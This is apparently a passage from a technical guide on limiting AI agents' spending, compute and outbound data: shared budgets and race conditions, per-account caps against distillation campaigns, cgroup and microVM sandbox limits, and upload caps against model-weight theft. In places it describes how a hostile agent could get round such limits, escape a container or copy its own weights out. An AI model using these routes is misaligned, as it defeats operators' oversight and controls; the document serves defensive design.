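| Photo checker | $3.00 | $0.60 | $0.80 to each of three sub-agents |
| Summary writer | $1.50 | $1.50 | Nothing |
| The seven agents at the bottom, together | $6.40 | $6.40 | Nothing |

The amounts in the "Keeps" column add up to $10. If each of the 11 agents had a separate $10 limit, they could spend $110 in total. If the claims investigator requests a fifth sub-agent with a $1 budget, the gateway rejects the request because the investigator has at most 50 cents left.

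The coordinator's guesses about difficulty will often be wrong, so Ye and Tan return unused money to a shared pool when an agent finishes. They calculate the pool as the original reserve plus everything returned. This formula never subtracts what the pool has already paid out, so an operator who copied it literally would overstate the balance. If the summary writer finishes after spending 40 cents, it returns $1.10. If the coordinator has already spent 30 cents of its reserve, the pool contains $1.80, but the formula gives $2.10. The gateway also has to wait for an agent's sub-agents to finish before returning their money, since they can still spend it.

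Rate limits divide in the same way. If the capacities of the sub-agents' token buckets add up to b and their refill rates add up to r, the sub-agents can together make at most b + rt requests in time t, the same as with a single bucket of capacity b and refill rate r. The shop could split its limit of 20 emails an hour equally among four sub-agents, but a sub-agent with six apologies to send would then have to wait even if the other three had none.

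### Experiments with Agent Contracts

Ye and Tan tested delegation with three agents, which researched a topic, analysed the findings and wrote a report. The agents shared 100,000 tokens and worked through 50 topics. The paper reports that the budgets given to the agents never violated the conservation rule, but this result doesn't cover the tokens they used. The software checks that the budgets add up before it delegates, so the result mainly shows that the check works.

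In one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software stopped it. If the other two agents had used the remaining 60,000, the total would have reached 116,000. The agent could exceed its budget because the software measures use after each action, and Ye and Tan acknowledge that it can't stop a single call that uses too many tokens. Reserving the maximum number of tokens each call could use before it runs would prevent such overruns.

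The paper reports its largest reduction in token use in a coding experiment. A pair of agents, one writing code and one reviewing it, attempted 70 programming problems with and without a contract. The contract allowed 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision, and the agents could see how much they had left. Without it, they had six rounds and no token limit. Average use fell from 34,606 tokens without the contract to 3,461 with it.

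The token budget probably contributed little to that saving, because the average run with a contract used only about 7% of it. The lower round limit and the reminders are more likely explanations. The agents solved 37 problems with the contract and 42 without it. Ye and Tan note that this difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.13), but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss.

The other two experiments tested single agents. On 24 crisis message-writing tasks, contracts cut token use by 23% with no clear change in quality, and one agent without a contract got stuck evaluating its own draft and never submitted it. On 50 logic puzzles, agents with a 30-second limit and no extended reasoning solved 70%, while agents with 90 seconds and a moderate amount of reasoning solved 86%. A parent agent that sets very tight limits for its sub-agents may therefore get worse work from them.

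### Sharing one balance

A parent can also let its sub-agents draw on one shared balance. No money then sits idle with a sub-agent that doesn't need it, but the sub-agents may check the balance at the same time. Suppose 30 cents remain and two sub-agents each want to make an 18-cent call:

1. Sub-agent A's program reads the balance and finds 30 cents.
2. Sub-agent B's program reads the balance before A's call has finished, and also finds 30 cents.
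3. Both programs compare 18 cents with 30 cents and make the call.
4. A's call finishes, and its program subtracts 18 cents, leaving 12.
5. B's call finishes, and its program subtracts 18 cents, leaving the balance 6 cents below zero.

Programmers call this a race condition, and it can also corrupt the recorded balance. If each program calculates 30 − 18 = 12 and writes the result back, the second write replaces the first. The balance then shows 12 cents left even though the sub-agents have already overspent by 6.

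The three-agent test in *Token Budgets*, in which a program with this fault overspent in all 30 runs, also compared ways of preventing it. Three careful programs, one of which Khan ran at two budgets, never overspent in 30 runs each. They differed in how much work they let through. The amounts in this table are in thousandths of a cent. Each call reserved 31 and actually cost 23:

| Program | Budget | Calls admitted per run | Spent per run | Runs over budget |
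|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared balance, no lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared balance, with a lock and reservations | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Balance split three ways | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Balance split three ways | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

The remaining careful program used a lock in another programming language and also admitted one call per run. Its spending isn't comparable because Khan gave it a much shorter prompt.

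Splitting the budget of 60 gave each sub-agent 20, less than the 31 it had to reserve for a call, so none of them could make one. The shared balance allowed one call but refused a second, although there was room to reserve another 31 once the first had settled at 23. A gateway that held the second request until then would have admitted both calls and used 46.

Khan wrote the balance-splitting program in Rust, whose compiler can reject code that uses the same budget twice. A developer can't introduce the race by forgetting a lock, because the faulty version doesn't compile. This protects against mistakes in the agent's program, but code outside that program can still bypass it, so an operator who distrusts the agent needs the check at the gateway.

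A shared balance can also be unfair. When Khan ran four sub-agents on a shared budget of 5 cents in the Rig framework, they spent 4 cents in total, but one made 11 calls and another made 2. The shop can prevent this by combining a shared balance with a ceiling for each sub-agent. With a $10 balance and three ceilings of $5, no sub-agent can spend more than half of it, and the total can't exceed $10 if every call must pass both checks. Ye and Tan's rule for delegated budgets would forbid those ceilings because they add up to $15, but the sub-agents' actual spending would still obey the conservation rule.

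### What to attach a limit to

The gateway looks up each limit by an identifier, such as a task number or a customer's account. Arcjet's *How to Enforce Token and Spend Budgets on AI Agents*, a guide from a company that sells rate-limiting software, recommends the user ID as the default identifier for customer-facing services. All of a user's tasks then draw on the same allowance, even if they run at the same time. Limiting how often a user can start a task isn't enough, because one task can involve 50 tool calls.

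The choice of identifier determines what someone has to do to get more:

| Limit attached to | What it bounds | How to get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Run | One task, including its sub-agents if they share its identifier | Start more runs |
| Agent | One agent across all its tasks | Start more agents |
| User | Everything one customer sets off | Open more accounts |
| Organisation | All users of one business | Register another organisation |
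| Payment source | All accounts that use one card or bank account | Use more cards |

Limits that cover more people are harder to get around, but they let one person use up everyone else's share. The shop can apply several limits at once and admit a call only if it fits within all of them. With limits of 50 cents per complaint, $2 per customer per day and $50 per day for the whole shop, a customer who files 1,000 false complaints can waste only $2 a day. But a customer with 25 accounts can use up the whole $50, and the support agent then can't answer anyone until the next day.

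As with task labels, none of these limits works if the caller can choose the identifier, because it can then claim a new allowance at will. Arcjet warns of the same problem with identifiers taken from a request header or from an argument the model supplies.

The gateway should therefore issue the identifiers itself and tie them to credentials that the agent can't forge. The simplest arrangement is for sub-agents to use their parent's credential, so they share its budget automatically. If the shop wants a separate limit for each sub-agent, the parent has to ask the gateway for a new credential. The gateway then records who the parent is and takes the new budget out of the parent's.

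Customers are harder to limit, because they choose their own email addresses and can open accounts for free. It helps to tie the limit to something they must pay for. The shop could allow 50 cents of model use per paid order, so that 1,000 false complaints would require 1,000 orders.

### Use spread over thousands of accounts

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models, but Anthropic forbids others from doing it with Claude.

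Anthropic puts the three campaigns at over 150,000, 3.4 million and 13 million exchanges. These add up to 16.55 million, which is consistent with the total and comes to about 690 exchanges per account. The average would be much higher for Moonshot, at 3,400 or more, because Anthropic says it used hundreds of accounts. Anthropic doesn't say how long the campaigns lasted, so we can't calculate a daily rate.

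A later case does allow that calculation. In a letter reported by Reuters, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of a larger campaign (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). The campaign allegedly generated over 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts from April 22 to June 5. Alibaba didn't immediately respond to Reuters. Both sets of figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses.

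Over those 45 days, each account made about 1,150 exchanges, or 26 a day. The shop's report writer makes 100 model calls in one busy hour. Even a limit of 100 exchanges per account per day would have allowed 25,000 accounts 2.5 million a day, about four times as many as the campaign made. Cutting the campaign by 90% would have required a limit below three a day, which is too low for the support agent because it needs three model calls to answer one complaint.

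The daily rate per active account was probably higher, because new accounts replace the ones that Anthropic bans. If each account lasted a week, it made about 165 exchanges a day. The report writer still makes more than that in two busy hours, so a limit on each account could hardly have stopped the campaign without also stopping ordinary customers. The total of 640,000 exchanges a day was much easier to notice, but only for someone who knew which accounts to add together.

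### Adding up use across accounts

Verifying customers' identities makes extra accounts more expensive. At 100 exchanges per account per day, a campaign of 640,000 exchanges a day needs 6,400 accounts. Setting them up costs $6,400 if each false account costs $1, but $320,000 if verification raises the cost to $50 each. Anthropic says it strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes that operators of fraudulent accounts exploited most.

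Payment data lets a company apply one limit to several accounts. If 250 of the shop's customer accounts pay with the same five cards, applying a $2 daily limit to each card instead of each account reduces their combined allowance from $500 to $10 a day. Anthropic found shared payment methods among the DeepSeek accounts, along with identical patterns of use and coordinated timing. A careful operator can avoid sharing payment methods by using more cards.

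The company can also link accounts that share a card, a device or a network address, treat every chain of linked accounts as one group, and limit the group's total. This doesn't require reading prompts, but the company has to keep more information about its customers. Weak evidence can also group unrelated people. Everyone in an office may share a network address, and one employee who also works from home can link the office to a second group. The company should probably require two kinds of evidence before it refuses requests because of a group's total.

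Resellers make the grouping less reliable. Anthropic describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. A hard limit on the whole network would have blocked those customers' requests too. Such networks also spread their traffic across Anthropic's own service and other companies' cloud platforms, so measuring a network's total usage would require those companies to share data. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with cloud providers and other AI companies.

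In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cited early evidence that new methods had cut the data collected by distillers by about 90% to 99%. The company had banned tens of thousands of accounts, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The other measures included usage caps, charges for blocked queries, controls on moving Claude's reasoning between accounts and a classifier that blocks attempts to extract it, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Neither report gives the caps' share of the reduction. The classifier blocks queries based on what they are meant to extract, so the result is weak evidence of what limits that ignore query content could achieve alone.

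## Limiting processor time and memory in the agent's sandbox

Caps on accounts and budgets cover what an agent asks other services to do, but not the programs it runs in its own sandbox. Suppose the shop adds a coding agent that maintains its website and runs the website's tests after each change. If a faulty test keeps requesting memory, it can use up the machine's memory and crash every other agent running on it, all without a model call. The gateway has no record of the test's memory use, so the operating system has to limit it.

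Sharma and Shah point out in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) that operating system limits don't replace the budget for model calls, because an agent can use unlimited model time while its own machine looks idle.

### Control groups

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, measures and limits processes (running programs) together in sets called control groups. Heo (2015) explains in *Control Group v2*, the kernel's official documentation, that the groups form a tree and that every process belongs to exactly one. A new process starts in the same group as the process that launched it, so if the coding agent writes a script that starts ten more programs, all of them count toward the agent's limits.

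| Setting | What it limits | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| `cpu.max` | Processor time per period | The processes wait for the next period |
| `memory.high` | Memory in use | The kernel slows the processes and tries to free memory |
| `memory.max` | Memory in use | The kernel kills a process if it can't free enough memory |
| `pids.max` | Number of processes | Attempts to start another process fail |
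| `io.max` | Bytes or operations per second on a disk | Reads and writes wait |

The processor limit works like a fixed window. A setting of `200000 100000` allows 200 milliseconds of processor time in every 100 milliseconds, or the equivalent of two processors. If the agent's tests keep four processors busy, they use up the allowance in 50 milliseconds and wait for the other 50, so they still finish but take twice as long.

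Memory is harder to limit because it holds data that the program still needs. Under pressure, the kernel can discard cached copies of files or move some data to disk, but it can't reduce how much memory a program needs. In extreme conditions, a group's memory use can exceed `memory.high`, but the kernel never kills a process for this. Heo recommends this setting when a separate program monitors the group and can give it more memory or end it. `memory.max` is the hard limit, which the kernel may enforce by killing processes. By default, it may kill just one process in the group, but the operator can set `memory.oom.group` to make it kill all of them.

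The operator can also stop a group directly. Writing 1 to `cgroup.freeze` halts every process in the group until the operator unfreezes it. Frozen processes use no processor time but keep their memory. Writing 1 to `cgroup.kill` kills every process in the group, including any that start while the kill is under way. Killing the whole group avoids the fault described in *Ring-0 by Default*, where the agent's software tracked a wrapper process and left the real one running.

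None of these settings limits how much the agent stores on disk. `io.max` limits only how fast the agent reads and writes, so the operator has to cap the size of the sandbox's disk separately.

### Why the agent can't raise its limits

Each setting is a file in the group's directory, so the operator keeps the agent from changing a limit by denying it write access to that file. The operator can let the agent create groups beneath its own and divide its allowance among them, but their combined use still can't exceed the limit on the agent's group. The agent also can't move a process out to a group with a higher limit, because that requires write access further up the tree.

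These limits depend on how the operator has set up the machine. An agent with administrator rights on the host can rewrite the files. Programs in a container (a sandbox that shares the host's kernel) often run as administrator inside it, so the operator should hide the host's files from them and turn on the option that makes the kernel reject such writes. The agent also must not have access to any service that starts programs on its behalf. With access to the host's container software, for example, it could start a second container with no limits.

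The kernel also has to work correctly. Heo describes its memory accounting as "not completely water-tight", and when two groups share an area of memory, the kernel may count it against either one. Programs in a container call the host's kernel directly, so a flaw in the kernel could also let the agent escape the container.

### Time limits and virtual machines

A processor quota doesn't stop a program that waits forever for a reply, and a busy program can run for weeks within its quota. Control groups have no setting for elapsed time, so a program outside the sandbox has to start a timer and kill the group when time runs out. A two-hour limit would have ended the report writer's weekend loop after 72 calls, at a cost of $12.96.

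Amazon's Lambda service uses two time limits. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) reports that a customer's function could run for at most 15 minutes per event in early 2019, and that Amazon replaced the environment it ran in after at most 12 hours.

Those environments are microVMs, small virtual machines that Amazon runs with its open-source program Firecracker. Each microVM has its own kernel, so an agent can have administrator rights inside it without gaining access to the host's control groups. The operator chooses how many processors and how much memory each microVM has. Firecracker relies on the host's kernel to share these among competing microVMs.

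Firecracker does limit disk and network use itself, because all that traffic passes through its virtual devices. For each device, the operator can cap operations (or network packets) per second and bytes per second. Incoming and outgoing network traffic have separate limits. The limiter is a token bucket, with an optional one-time burst to speed up booting. Agache and colleagues put the limiter outside the virtual machine because "we do not trust the guest to implement its own limits".

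The operator should measure the rate that such a limiter actually delivers. Cloud Hypervisor, a similar program, bases its limiter on Firecracker's, according to its *I/O Throttling* document. An older version of that document warns that disk operations stop for a fixed 100 milliseconds whenever the bucket is empty. A bucket of 10 operations that refills every 10 milliseconds should allow 1,000 operations a second, but if the agent empties it immediately after every pause, only about 100 operations a second get through.

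### How much memory coding agents use

In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much processor time and memory coding agents use when nothing limits them. They ran Claude Code 144 times on software repair tasks, covering 111 tasks with the model GLM-4.7-Flash on a local machine and 33 of the same tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 in the cloud. They gave each run its own container and recorded its processor and memory use every second.

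The agents used little processor time, averaging 13.2% of one processor with Haiku and 7.6% with GLM on a machine with 24 processors. Memory use was much more uneven. Claude Code itself used about 185 MB throughout, and the commands it ran pushed the total to between 500 MB and 2 GB for a second or two at a time.

In the most extreme task, on the medical imaging library pydicom, memory use peaked at 4,060 MB, 15.4 times its average of 264 MB. The paper's abstract includes this ratio but omits that it comes from one task. The lightest task peaked at 197 MB.

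An operator can't easily predict which tasks will need the most memory. The number of exchanges with the model had almost no correlation with peak memory. The kind of command mattered much more. Git commands, which track versions of code, added 13.5 MB on average, while the heaviest 5% of Haiku's test runs each added at least 518 MB.

Zheng and colleagues also ran one task three times. The runs took 402, 222 and 259 seconds, a 1.8-fold spread, and produced entirely different solutions. This is weak evidence about run time, and they report no comparable figures for memory.

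They found "retry groups", which they define as three or more consecutive shell commands running the same test, in 85% of the Haiku runs and 97% of the GLM runs. The longest group had 56 repeats. Many of these are probably ordinary work, because a careful programmer also reruns the tests after each fix. But memory sometimes built up by as much as 502 MB over the repeats, so a limit high enough for the first test run could be too low for a later one.

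### How many sandboxes fit

Suppose the shop has a machine with 128 GB of memory and wants to guarantee each sandbox its full limit. Ignoring what the machine itself needs, the limit determines how many sandboxes fit:

| `memory.max` per sandbox | Sandboxes in 128 GB | The pydicom task |
|---|---|---|
| 4 GB | 32 | Finishes, using 6% of its allowance on average |
| 2 GB | 64 | Loses a process when the tests exceed 2 GB |
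| 264 MB, its average | 496 | Loses a process almost as soon as the tests start |

Even at Haiku's higher average, agents in 32 sandboxes would keep only about 4 of the 24 processors busy, so the machine would run out of memory long before it ran out of processor time.

If the memory limit is set at average use, the tests have only 79 MB beyond the 185 MB that Claude Code itself uses. At 3 GB a second, the fastest growth Zheng and colleagues recorded, the tests would fill that 79 MB in about 26 milliseconds. An ordinary monitoring program takes tens of milliseconds to notice a shortage and respond, so it could easily act too late.

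Setting `memory.high` to the same level would avoid the kill, but the tests would still need 4 GB, so the kernel would slow every process in the group and try to free memory. It can't distinguish the tests' memory from Claude Code's, so the agent would slow down too.

The shop could instead give each sandbox a 4 GB limit and run more than 32. Linux permits this, because the limits may add up to more memory than the machine has. If 100 sandboxes each use 185 MB most of the time and 4,060 MB for 2% of the time, their constant use takes up about 18 GB, which leaves room for 29 bursts at once. On average two sandboxes would be bursting, and if the bursts were independent, the chance of 30 coinciding would be practically zero.

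Agache and colleagues call this kind of sharing a statistical bet and warn that it requires workloads to be unrelated. If the shop starts all 100 agents on the hour and they all run tests ten minutes later, the machine runs out of memory. A hostile agent could also hold its full 4 GB permanently, so the shop can't treat the average as a guarantee.

### What a kill costs

If the kernel kills a small web service, another copy can usually take over right away. Zheng and colleagues argue that killing an agent is more disruptive, for three reasons. Starting the container and the agent took 31% to 48% of the total time in their runs. Killing the process also destroys the agent's working state, including its history of what it has read and tried. And a new run may take a completely different path and may not reach the same solution.

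Memory use tended to peak about 65% of the way through a run. Killing an average GLM run of 10.8 minutes at that point would lose about seven minutes of work, and the operator would have to pay for the model calls again.

How much is lost depends on the design. If the kernel kills only the test program, the agent can read the error and continue. An agent whose history is stored outside the sandbox would lose even less. But for an agent like the ones in the study, with everything in one container, the loss from a tight hard limit can easily outweigh the memory saved.

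### AgentCgroup's remedy

Besides taking these measurements, Zheng and colleagues built a controller, also called AgentCgroup, that tries to avoid kills. It has three parts:

- A wrapper around the shell puts each command in its own control group beneath the agent's group. A test run can then have a different limit from a Git command.
- Small programs loaded into the kernel respond to memory pressure within microseconds. They delay memory requests from low-priority work, and freeze it if delays aren't enough.
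- Before a command, the agent can declare whether it expects to need a lot of memory, and the wrapper sets `memory.high` accordingly. If the command still fails for lack of memory, the wrapper adds a plain-language explanation to the error output and suggests a smaller job.

The third part relies on the agent's cooperation. An agent could declare high memory use for every command or ignore the suggestion. It could also avoid the wrapper, which intercepts only one common way of running shell commands. A program started another way would stay in the agent's main group without its own limit.

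If the agent doesn't cooperate, the operator can still limit its group's total use, and the kernel can still impose delays and freezes, provided the operator sets the priorities. The researchers tested only these parts under memory pressure. They replayed three recorded memory patterns at 50 times normal speed, which together needed about 1,233 MB when only 1,100 MB was available. Without the controller, the kernel killed one of the three processes. With it, all three finished, and the high-priority one took only 2.8% longer. No live agent took part, so the test doesn't show whether agents declare their needs accurately or respond sensibly to the explanations.

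### TideSand

Slowing a command down can also distort the agent's measurements. If the coding agent is trying to make the website faster, it times each version of the code, and a test that gets six processors instead of ten will make a good change look bad. *TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore delays commands before they start, so that they run at full speed once started.

TideSand puts a proxy between the agent and the model. When the model's reply contains a command, the proxy holds the reply until the machine has enough processor capacity. To the agent, the delay looks like a slow model. The proxy estimates the command's processor use from the sandbox's last three substantial commands. It adds this estimate to current use and the unused part of recent reservations, and releases the reply if the total is at most 70% of the machine's processors. On a machine with 50 processors,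 the threshold is 35. With 26 in use and 3 reserved but unused, a command estimated to need 5 can start, but one estimated to need 8 has to wait.

This resembles reserving money before a model call, except that the estimate can be too low. TideSand therefore saves a copy of some sandboxes before heavy commands. If the machine stays overloaded for three seconds, TideSand stops some of those commands, restores the saved copies and runs the commands again later. It did this for fewer than 0.5% of commands. With a saved copy, an agent's working state can survive a stop, which Zheng and colleagues had ruled out. If a sandbox is waiting for the model when memory runs short, TideSand moves the sandbox's memory to disk and reads it back before the next command.

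Li and colleagues tested TideSand by replaying recorded runs from three sets of tasks, each with two models. TideSand completed 3.8 to 10 times as many tool calls per hour as a system that reserved each sandbox's full allowance. They also counted how many calls ran less than 10% slower than on a machine with no competing work. By this measure, TideSand did 7% to 44% better than the systems that shared resources more loosely, at similar throughput.

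The clearest benefit was in a test where agents speed up numerical programs. Li and colleagues scored the same finished programs under each system. Compared with a fully reserved run, scores differed by an average of 77% under loose sharing, 4% under TideSand, and 1% when they repeated the reserved run. Processors were often the scarce resource in these experiments, so the finding that memory runs out first may not extend beyond software repair.

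TideSand also outperformed AgentCgroup, whose share of calls running at close to full speed was 9% to 42% lower. But the version of AgentCgroup tested couldn't create a separate group for each command, and AgentCgroup aims to prevent kills, which this measure doesn't capture.

TideSand doesn't need the agent to declare anything, but its proxy reads the names of the tools in the model's replies, so it isn't payload-blind. Running a command twice is also risky if the command affects anything outside the sandbox, because restoring a saved copy can't recall a sent email. The shop should therefore use this feature only for commands such as tests.

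A hostile agent could also make the estimate too low by running three light commands and then a very heavy one. TideSand would then have no copy to restore, because it saves one only if a command has reserved at least half of its sandbox's processor limit. The control group would still hold the agent to its own processor and memory limits, which the shop should set low enough that one sandbox at its maximum can't bring down the machine.

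## Limiting the volume of data that leaves

Limits on processor time and memory stop an agent from monopolizing its machine, but they don't restrict how much data it sends out. The operator can limit that by capping the bytes that leave through the network exit each day.

A byte cap is most useful when the data worth stealing is much larger than the data that has to leave. The clearest example is a language model's weights, the billions of numbers that the model learns in training and needs to run. Someone who copies the weights can run the model on other machines, where the developer can't monitor it or block harmful requests. A 1,000-token reply is about 4 kilobytes of text, so weights of 1 terabyte (TB, a trillion bytes) are as large as about 250 million replies. A cap can therefore leave room for customers' replies and still make the weights slow to copy out.

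The shop rents its models, so this threat mainly concerns companies that run their own. They have to consider outside attackers, dishonest employees, and agents, since a model working inside their systems might try to copy itself out. Anthropic assessed this last risk in its February 2026 risk report.

### The upload-limit proposal

The argument for protecting weights this way goes back to *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Greenblatt, 2024). Exfiltration is the unauthorized removal of data. Later work builds on this post, though Greenblatt doesn't claim to have invented the idea or to be a security expert.

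Greenblatt's most ambitious version limits the total data that leaves over a model's whole life. If all the replies a model ever sends take up less space than its weights, a thief couldn't get all the weights out over the network even by replacing every reply with stolen data. Greenblatt imagines a future model with 100 TB of weights that writes a 100,000-token book for each of the world's 8 billion people, or 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens in total. If the developer could compress the books to 0.1 bits per token, they would take up 10 TB, a tenth the size of the weights.

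That much compression is optimistic. In an experiment included in Greenblatt's post, Fabien Roger got below 1 bit per token with small open models, but reaching 0.1 looked unlikely without further measures. At 1 bit per token, the books would be as large as the weights.

Popular models now seem to send out too much data for a lifetime limit to be practical. A reader of Rinberg's *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026), a post that develops the proposal, roughly estimated from companies' public statements that a data centre sends out 1 to 10 TB of model output a day and that a leading model's weights take up 1 to 10 TB. If these figures are right, a popular model takes between a few hours and ten days to send out as much data as its weights contain. A daily cap is still possible, but it can only slow a theft.

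Greenblatt allowed for this, giving upload limits about a 25% chance of cheaply ruling out all theft short of a physical break-in and about a 60% chance of at least being a useful line of defence.

### How long a theft would take

Let S be the number of bytes the thief has to send, C the cap in bytes per day and f the share of the cap that the thief can use. The thief sends fC bytes a day, so after t days the total is fCt. The theft is complete when this equals S, which gives:

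t = S / (f × C)

Suppose the weights take up 1 TB and the developer caps outbound data at 1 TB a day. A thief who can use the whole allowance needs one day to steal the weights, while one who can use only 1% of it needs 100 days. If the developer compresses replies to a tenth of their size and lowers the cap to 0.1 TB a day, both thefts take ten times as long.

The thief can compress too. Brown and Mazeika, in *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, report that an attacker could shrink weights by a factor of up to 16 "with minimal trade-offs", because a stolen copy doesn't have to be ready to run when it arrives. This reduces S:

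| Cap | Thief's share | Time for 1 TB | Time if the thief compresses it 16-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB a day | 100% | 1 day | 1.5 hours |
| 1 TB a day | 1% | 100 days | 6 days |
| 0.1 TB a day | 100% | 10 days | 15 hours |
| 0.1 TB a day | 1% | 1,000 days | 63 days |

Compressing the replies helps only if the developer also lowers the cap. If the cap stays at 1 TB a day, the compressed replies to customers use a tenth of it, and the thief can use the rest without affecting customers.

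The formula gives a minimum time that doesn't depend on how the attacker broke in, because even an attacker who controls every server behind the cap can't send more than the cap allows. This holds only if the cap covers every connection, which requires default-deny networking, and the attacker can't change it. Greenblatt suggests putting several independent meters on the outgoing cable and using a cable that physically can't carry data much faster than the limit. He accepts that someone could still carry the weights out of the building on a disk.

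### What the estimate depends on

Spare capacity can make a cap almost useless. Customers don't send requests at an even rate, so the cap has to be higher than average use. Suppose replies average 1 TB a day and the developer sets the cap at 2 TB to cope with busy hours. The thief can use the spare 1 TB to send out all the weights in a day without causing any customer's request to fail.

A token bucket with a small burst allowance reduces this problem. If it refills at 1.1 TB a day, only about 0.1 TB a day is spare, and the theft takes about ten days. However, the developer then has less room for a day of unusually heavy demand.

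To use the full cap, the thief has to displace customers' replies. As another reader of Rinberg's post suggested, someone would surely notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. If staff cut the connection after two hours, the thief has about 83 GB, a twelfth of the weights. So the one-day figure matters less than whether staff can respond before the theft is complete, and Rinberg presents the cap mainly as a way to give them time.

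A thief who has copied only some of a model's weights might come back later for the rest. Greenblatt suggests regularly rearranging the weights in ways that don't affect the model's behaviour, such as changing the order of its neurons. Pieces copied at different times then don't fit together unless the thief works out how to realign them.

The 1% share is an illustration, and nobody has measured the true figure. Greenblatt argues that it would be small, because a thief would struggle to fake a huge amount of traffic for long, and customers would notice if their replies got worse. Developers can also check replies. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes estimating the probability that the claimed model produced each token, which bounds how much data a capable attacker could send out through ordinary replies.

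The daily volume of text is also uncertain. Rinberg estimates OpenAI's output at about 1 TB a day, but his inputs give about 4 TB. He starts from a trillion tokens a day at OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. At 2 bytes each, that is 2 TB, not the 500 GB he states. He then halves the figure to exclude input and multiplies it by four to estimate OpenAI's output. With a cap of 4 TB a day, a thief using the whole connection would need six hours to take 1 TB.

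Replies that contain images or audio are much larger than text replies. In *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, Karvonen (2024) expects them to be harder to handle and suggests compressing them with weaker models. Employees also add to the traffic when they download logs and test results. Greenblatt would have them work in a neighbouring data centre with its own upload limit, so that most of this data never reaches the outside.

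Smaller models are easier to steal because they have fewer bytes to send and, since they are cheap to run, often produce more text relative to their size. Rinberg also considers a company that runs a public model with a private add-on, a small set of extra weights trained on the company's data. If the add-on takes up 100 MB and the company allows 1 GB a day to leave, a thief using all of that bandwidth needs 2.4 hours to steal it.

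Each site that serves a model needs a copy of its weights, so a thief who breaks into several sites can take a different part of the weights from each. Suppose ten sites share the 1 TB of daily traffic equally, each capped at 0.1 TB a day. Stealing the weights would take ten days from one site, but only one day from all ten.

Some of those sites may belong to other companies. Anthropic serves Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as directly, so its security depends partly on theirs. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that the company's promise to resist corporate espionage also covers spies within those three partners. A cap on data leaving Anthropic's own network wouldn't help against those spies.

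### Compressing the replies

Greenblatt's method for compressing replies uses two copies of a weaker model whose theft the developer could tolerate, one behind the cap with the strong model and the other outside. The strong model writes a reply, and the weaker model behind the cap predicts each of its tokens. Arithmetic coding then encodes the reply, using fewer bits for tokens that the weaker model gave a higher probability. A token with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so a token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand takes about 10. The outside copy makes the same predictions, which are used to recover the exact reply. The customer's prompt came from outside, so it doesn't have to be sent out again.

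*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) tested this by using Mistral-7B, a small open model, to compress replies from a large collection of real chatbot conversations. The compressed replies averaged 0.18 of their original size. With add-ons trained on particular topics, such as code or fiction, the ratio fell to 0.09, or 0.10 when software chose the add-on from the prompt alone. The tenfold compression in the worked example is therefore realistic for ordinary chat. The original size here is that of the reply stored as token numbers, at about 2 bytes each, which is already about half the size of plain text.

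They also tried two methods that change the reply:

| Method | Compressed size as a share of the original | Time for 1 TB, if the thief has the whole lowered cap |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B alone | 0.18 | 5.6 days |
| Mistral-7B with an add-on chosen from the prompt | 0.10 | 10 days |
| A short rewrite, then compression | 0.034 to 0.039 | 26 to 29 days |
| Ten yes/no answers | 0.0006 to 0.004 | 250 days or more |

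The times assume that replies would fill 1 TB a day without compression and that the developer lowers the cap in proportion. The last two rows are less certain, because the researchers tested those methods on benchmark problems with checkable answers, not on ordinary conversations. A shorter rewrite may be enough for a maths problem but not for a customer's request for a detailed explanation.

The yes/no method sends only ten bits of the strong model's output over the capped connection. Claude Haiku, a small model, drafts an answer and asks ten questions about it, such as whether a certain step is correct. Claude Opus, the strong model, answers each question yes or no, and Haiku revises its draft. The questions don't have to be sent over the connection either, because the developer can run Haiku on both sides to generate them.

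This is far from replacing full replies. On grade-school maths problems that Opus could solve and Haiku couldn't, Haiku got 23.3% right after Opus answered its questions and 19.1% right after answering them itself, so most of the improvement came from Haiku checking its own work. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, the figures were 7.9% and 6.5%. Opus also had the correct solution when it answered, which it wouldn't have for a real customer's question.

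Exact compression requires the two copies of the weaker model to make identical predictions. Small numerical differences between machines can make the predictions differ, and one mismatch may garble the rest of the reply.

Enforcing the cap doesn't require reading the replies, although compressing them does. If an attacker takes over the compressor and fills its output with stolen data, the network exit still counts every byte. Karvonen proposes an alternative that depends more on reading content. A filter would use a small secret model to judge whether outgoing text looks natural, and would limit the volume of anything suspicious. With 1 GB a day of unfiltered or suspicious data allowed out, stealing 2 TB of weights would take 2,000 days, unless the thief can get past the filter.

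### Anthropic's egress bandwidth controls

Anthropic began using caps of this kind when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "egress bandwidth controls" that restrict how fast data can leave the secure environments where Anthropic keeps model weights. The company called these controls preliminary and more experimental than its other new security measures. An early benefit was that setting the limits forced Anthropic to find out how data left its systems, which helped it detect and respond to attacks.

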